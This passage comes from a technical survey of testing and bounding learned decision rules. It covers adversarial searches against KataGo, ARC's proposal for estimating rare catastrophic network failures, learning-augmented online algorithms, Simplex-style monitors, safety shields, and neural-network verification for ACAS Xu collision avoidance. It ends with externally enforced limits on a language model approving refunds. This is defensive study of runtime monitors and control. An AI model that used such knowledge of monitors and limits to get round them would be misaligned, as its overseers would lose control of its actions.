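The first two rows compare the heuristic's result with the optimum. For the second, a researcher had conjectured that the ratio between them never exceeds 2, and the new cases disprove this. The last row concerns running time. The Nemhauser–Ullmann method adds items one at a time and keeps a list of the worthwhile combinations, and the score is the list's greatest length along the way divided by its final length. Local search, which changed the numbers for 20 items for three minutes per attempt, never scored above 1.93, so a tester who relied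 on it would have had good reason to think that 2 was the limit. FunSearch found a case with a score more than 300 times as high, and people extended it into a family of cases whose score grows faster than any power of the number of items.

### How much a failed search shows

When a search finds nothing, what matters is the chance $s$ that it would have found a serious failure if there was one. If the tester first thought that such a failure existed with probability $q$, the probability after an unsuccessful search is

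$$\frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}.$$

If there is initially a 50% probability that a rule fails on at least one case, a search that finds no such case lowers that probability. It falls to about 5% if the search had a 95% chance of finding a failure that existed, but only to about 49% if that chance was 5%.

Nobody knows $s$ exactly, and it is easy to overestimate. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against the nine-round version of KataGo until it stopped improving, and it won only 4% of games against 4,096 steps of search. A second attempt using a different method also failed at high levels of search. Another adversary beat the same version in 42% of games against 16 times as much search, so the two earlier failures were poor evidence that the defence was nearly complete. Three of the adversaries in the nine rounds had also done poorly against the versions they trained on. The final adversary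 beat those versions too, so those three had probably got stuck in training.

A tester can estimate $s$ by running the search on rules with known faults. For example, if an attack method cannot rediscover the ring attack on the undefended KataGo, its failure on a new version is little evidence that the version lacks faults. Known faults may be easier to find than unknown ones, so the estimate will tend to be too high. It also helps to report how much computation the search used, whether it had access to the rule's internals, and whether it accounted for the rule's defences.

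### Estimating failures from a network's structure

Random tests and adversaries both have to run the rule on particular cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, instead wants to use a neural network's structure to calculate how often it fails. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) is motivated by a training scheme that looks for inputs on which a model does something catastrophic and trains the model to behave better on them. The scheme requires an estimate of how often catastrophes occur, and sampling can't give a useful one if they are rare enough.

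Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The combined chance is $10^{-18}$, so a tester would need about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see it once. Someone who knew the three conditions, and knew they were independent, could estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply the results. Real networks have far more complicated structure. ARC expects a full explanation of a network to be as large as the network itself and possibly unreadable to people, so an algorithm would read it instead.

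ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context, such as the question asked about the network, and $x$ is a random input. The principle holds that for every network design there is an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation $\pi$, such that for every error level $\varepsilon$:

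- $G$ takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs.
- $G$ is at least as accurate as the average of those runs, over random contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

- $G$ is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

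Without the contexts, the explanation could simply state the answer. The last condition has no formal definition yet, but ARC gives an example. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, and nothing known about its structure explains why. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1 for the average output, while a mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 inputs it has checked, without extrapolating to the rest.

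An estimator that is only as accurate as sampling would not be enough to detect rare failures. With a failure rate of one in a million and 10,000 sampled runs, the formula allows a typical error of one in 100,000, which is ten times the failure rate. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because training gives them structure it can exploit, but this is a further conjecture.

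The results in the 2025 post concern much simpler objects. ARC has a method for estimating how much of a high-dimensional sphere satisfies a set of random linear conditions. The method competes with sampling in theory and in practice, and ARC has extended it to a few related problems. ARC also has a successful experiment and a proof sketch for networks with random weights and very wide layers, and a partial solution for two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer.

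A developer would also have to find the explanation. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could build it alongside training, using about as much computing as the training itself and so roughly doubling the total. None of the 2025 results covers a network in which every layer is trained.

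## Putting a guaranteed limit around an unguaranteed rule

A rule may have a serious fault even if a search for failures finds none. A designer can limit the damage in advance by placing the rule inside a larger system with a guarantee that holds whatever the rule does. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the rule's surroundings, such as how quickly a vehicle can brake. Unlike the statistical certificates that compare a new rule with an old one, it doesn't depend on a sample of cases.

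### Algorithms that use predictions

Computer scientists have closely studied such limits for online problems, in which someone must act before knowing the future. They judge a method by its competitive ratio, the largest factor by which its result can be worse than that of the best plan made with hindsight. For example, Best Fit uses at most 1.7 times the optimal number of bins.

If a learned model predicts the future, the ratio depends on how wrong the prediction is. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, use two measures. Consistency is the ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and robustness is the largest ratio however wrong it is. (This "consistency" is unrelated to the consistency checks that testers use.)

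The main example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how many days of skiing lie ahead. With hindsight, the best plan costs 100 or the number of days, whichever is less. Without a forecast, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. In the worst case, the season ends that day, and the skier has paid 199 instead of 100. That ratio is just under 2, and no method that fixes the buying day in advance can guarantee a lower one.

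Suppose a learned model forecasts the length of the season. The obvious method is to buy on the first day if the forecast is 100 days or more, and otherwise keep renting. This is optimal when the forecast is right, but its cost has no limit when the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is 90 days and the season lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100.

Kumar and colleagues limit the loss with a trust parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the forecast. If the skis cost $b$ to buy, the skier buys on day $\lambda b$ when the forecast is for a long season and on day $b/\lambda$ when it is for a short one. With $b = 100$, rent of 1 per day, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a forecast of a long season, the skier rents for 49 days and buys on day 50, paying 149 in total. The optimum is 100 if the season is long but only 50 if it ends on day 50, in which case the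 skier has paid almost three times the optimum.

The general limits follow from the same reasoning. After a long forecast, the skier pays at most $b + \lambda b$. The optimum is $b$ if the forecast is right, and $\lambda b$ in the worst case, a season that ends on the buying day. The two ratios are

$$\frac{b+\lambda b}{b} = 1+\lambda, \qquad \frac{b+\lambda b}{\lambda b} = 1+\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

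If the forecast is short and turns out right, the skier only rents, which is optimal. If it is short but wrong, the skier pays at most $b + b/\lambda$ when the optimum is $b$, and the ratio is again $1 + 1/\lambda$.

| Trust parameter | Buying day, long forecast | Buying day, short forecast | Limit if the forecast is right | Limit however wrong it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
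| 0.25 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 (ignores the forecast) | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

The trade-off is unavoidable. To pay at most 1.5 times the optimum after a correct long forecast, the skier has to buy by day 51. If the season ends on day 51, the skier has then paid 150 instead of 51. Choosing the buying day at random improves the terms. With a suitable $\lambda$, the expected cost is at most 1.22 times the optimum if the forecast is right and about 3.1 times if it is not. Wei and Zhang proved tight lower bounds on the trade-off in 2020, according to *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026). (The 2018 version of the ski-rental paper gave a slightly better robustness limit for the random method, until a reader found a mistake in the proof.)

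In simulations with seasons of 1 to 400 days, the method with $\lambda = 0.5$ did better on average than the best method without forecasts, even when the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 200 days. But when a long season is forecast, the method costs 50 less than buying on day 100 if the forecast is right, and 99 more if the season ends on day 50.

Consistency and robustness describe only perfect and terrible predictions, whereas most predictions are slightly wrong. Suppose a seller receives offers one at a time, can accept only one, and has a forecast that the highest will be 100. A method that waits for exactly 100 turns down 99 and may end up with the worst offer of all. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) warns that even methods with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness can perform much worse after a tiny error.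 One remedy, from *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), is to design for all errors up to a stated size, not only for zero error. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) also points to methods that let the user specify how performance may decline as the error grows.

Sometimes a designer can run a trusted and an untrusted method side by side. Suppose a computer must process jobs of unknown length so that the sum of their finishing times is as small as possible. Running the shortest job first is optimal, so a rule that relies on predicted lengths can do very well or very badly, depending on the predictions. Giving every unfinished job an equal share of the computer keeps the sum within twice the optimum. If each method gets half of the computer's time, neither takes more than twice as long as it would alone, since any work the other does only helps.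 The sum is therefore at most four times the optimum, however bad the predictions are. Kumar and colleagues prove a limit of 1.5 times the optimum when the predictions are perfect.

*Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* (2026) gives a similar result for choosing sets to cover items as they arrive. A combination of $m$ methods has an objective value at most $m$ times the lowest value among those methods, so including one method with a guarantee also limits the objective value of the combination.

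### Switching to a verified controller

A vehicle can follow a learned controller until it needs a safer one. This design, called the Simplex architecture, combines the learned controller with a simpler backup that has a safety proof, and a monitor selects which one controls the vehicle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

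The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, in which the system has not broken any limit, from recoverable ones, from which the backup can keep it within the limits forever. Suppose a warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at 4 metres per second, and its backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 metres to stop. At 3 metres from the wall, the robot is still in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the robot can no longer stop in time.

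The monitor also needs a margin for the time between checks. If $v$ is the robot's top speed, $a$ its braking rate and $\Delta t$ the time between checks, the learned controller may stay in charge only if the distance to the wall satisfies

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,\Delta t.$$

The monitor checks every half second, and the robot can travel 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at the first check where the robot is less than 6 metres away.

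This guarantee holds whatever the learned controller does, provided that the distance sensor is accurate, the monitor finishes its calculation in time, and the brakes work as the model predicts. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the robot needs 8 metres to stop and hits the wall. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, not against faults in the backup or the monitor.

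A backup can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed roll and pull-up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Other designs allow an unverified backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks during operation, and prove that the resulting system is safe. In such designs, the monitor checks a proposed sequence of commands before the system relies on it, and returns to a stored safe sequence if the check fails or takes too long. In one of their case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

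### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield blocks a learned rule's unsafe actions and leaves the rest available. Suppose a water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Its valve adds 10 litres a minute and, once opened, has to stay open for three minutes. Users draw between 0 and 4 litres a minute. If the valve opens when the tank contains more than 70 litres and nobody draws any water, the tank overflows. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 70 litres, and also blocks leaving it closed below 4 litres. Between those levels, the learned rule can open the valve or leave it closed.

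A computer can find the safe states by elimination. It starts with $S_0$, the set of all states that break no limit, and repeatedly computes

$$S_{k+1} = \{s \in S_k : \text{some action keeps the next state in } S_k \text{ whatever happens}\}.$$

The first round removes the state in which the tank holds 95 litres and the valve must stay open for another minute. The second removes the state with 85 litres and two minutes left, because it could lead to the first. When the set stops shrinking, every remaining state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set, and the shield permits only such actions. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) gives the formal definition, in which a state is safe if some strategy keeps the system among safe states whatever the environment does.

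*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes putting a shield either before the learner, where it lists the safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces any unsafe choice. Both versions need a simplified model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety. For example, the tank's limit of 70 litres would be wrong if users could pour water back in.

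When no action is completely safe, as when an agent walks along a slippery cliff, a shield can block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically from a simulated environment and computes the shield once, before training. The threshold has to be chosen carefully because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

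### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn aircraft of possible collisions and advise how to avoid them. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and what their sensors report, with penalties for both collisions and unnecessary alerts. They used it to score every piece of advice in every modelled situation. The resulting table gives the best advice under the model, so its optimality depends on the model being right.

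ACAS Xu, the version for drones, tells an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". An early table for choosing this advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many flight computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each network has 300 hidden units, and together they need less than 3 megabytes. They don't reproduce the table exactly, so the table's proof of optimality doesn't apply to them.

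In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and four colleagues described a solver that can prove statements about such networks. Each hidden unit outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger. Once the solver fixes which of the two applies to every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations. Trying all $2^{300}$ combinations is impossible, so the solver fixes a unit only when it has to. To prove a property, it looks for an input that violates it and shows that none exists. The team tested ten properties, including these:

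| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are good) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
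| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is either that or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

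The team later judged the 35 failures acceptable because they reflected only the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice. The last failure was a real disagreement with the table.

None of these proofs shows that the networks are optimal. A network that always advised "strong right" would satisfy the third and fourth properties in the table, but it would send aircraft off course even when there was no reason to turn. A proof of optimality would have to show that the network gives the best-scoring advice in every situation.

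Verification has become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a time limit of about two minutes for each combination. They proved the property in 139 and found violations in 47. In 2017, proving the first property for 41 networks took almost 110 hours in total. Larger networks remain difficult. The best tool answered 38 of 60 hard questions about image classifiers.

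The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the overall winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the competition's main track. Some verifiers can now produce proofs that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shorten such proofs, partly on the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

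### From correct advice to a safe flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters under favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft receiving advice followed it immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran defined a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

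The search starts from every possible near collision and works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks' advice would have led to that near collision. Rounding the inputs to a grid keeps the number of positions manageable. If the search runs out of earlier positions, the rounded system is safe. If it reaches a position from which an encounter could begin, it has found a possible collision, which is then replayed without rounding.

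The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path, and the network turned it back. In another, the network advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came within range, about 10 nautical miles, but the slow aircraft still didn't get clear in time. Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when the protected aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the other at 185. They also proved it safe for every modelled speed of the other aircraft when the protected one flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, just below those speeds, they found a near collision in the original system, whereas the failures in 300 million random simulations all occurred at speeds below 453 feet per second.

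Checking whole encounters is harder than checking a network alone, because the verifier must also account for how the aircraft moves. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tries to extend the fast methods for networks to whole encounters. Another approach, VerSAILLE, starts with a proof that any controller that stays within certain limits is safe forever, then verifies that the network stays within them. *Vancomycert* (2026) reports that VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on collision-avoidance problems.

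In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compare the network's advice with the table at every grid point and store the correct answer wherever the two differ, so they don't have to verify the network. During flight, the system looks for a stored answer first and uses the network only if there is none. For a simplified horizontal system, the networks were right at 99.65% of points, and the networks and stored answers together took up less than 5 megabytes. A simplified vertical system needed about 223 megabytes, which still fits in a flight computer with 512 megabytes.

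The combined system gives exactly the table's advice at the grid points, so it is as good as the table under the table's own model. Between grid points, it rounds to the nearest one, but the guarantee does not show that this advice is right. The simplified horizontal system also assumes fixed speeds for both aircraft. A table for the full range of conditions would have about 20,000 times as many points per network.

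### What the limits cost

A limit reduces performance whenever it overrides a good decision. If a learned controller is 10% cheaper to run than the backup, but the backup is used 40% of the time, the saving falls to about 6%. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that quick switching tests become overly cautious when they rely on a restrictive estimate of what the backup can handle. An owner can measure the loss by simulating the learned rule on the same cases with and without the limit.

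Switching later recovers some performance but leaves less room for error. The robot's monitor could switch at 4.4 metres from the wall instead of 6 if it checked ten times a second. But if its distance readings arrived half a second late, the robot would be up to 2 metres closer to the wall than the monitor calculated and could hit it. The designer therefore has to add every delay to the margin, including the time the brakes take to respond. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using failures found in testing to set the monitor's thresholds.

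A computer can easily check a limit like "stay 500 feet apart," but a goal like "do not give harmful medical advice" is hard to express as such a limit. One of the 2026 competition's problem sets tests something close to the second goal, using small networks that sort sentences into two classes. Its creators reworded each sentence in several ways, converted the versions into lists of numbers, and drew a box around them. The verifier then had to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the same class. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 violations. A proof covers only the box, so a harmful request worded in a way that nobody thought of may lie outside it.

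When nobody can define a good decision precisely, a designer can still limit what the rule does. Suppose a company lets a language model approve refunds of up to $50 each and at most 20 a day, and a separate program enforces both limits. However poor the model's judgement, it cannot pay out more than $1,000 a day, though it could still refund the wrong customers every time.
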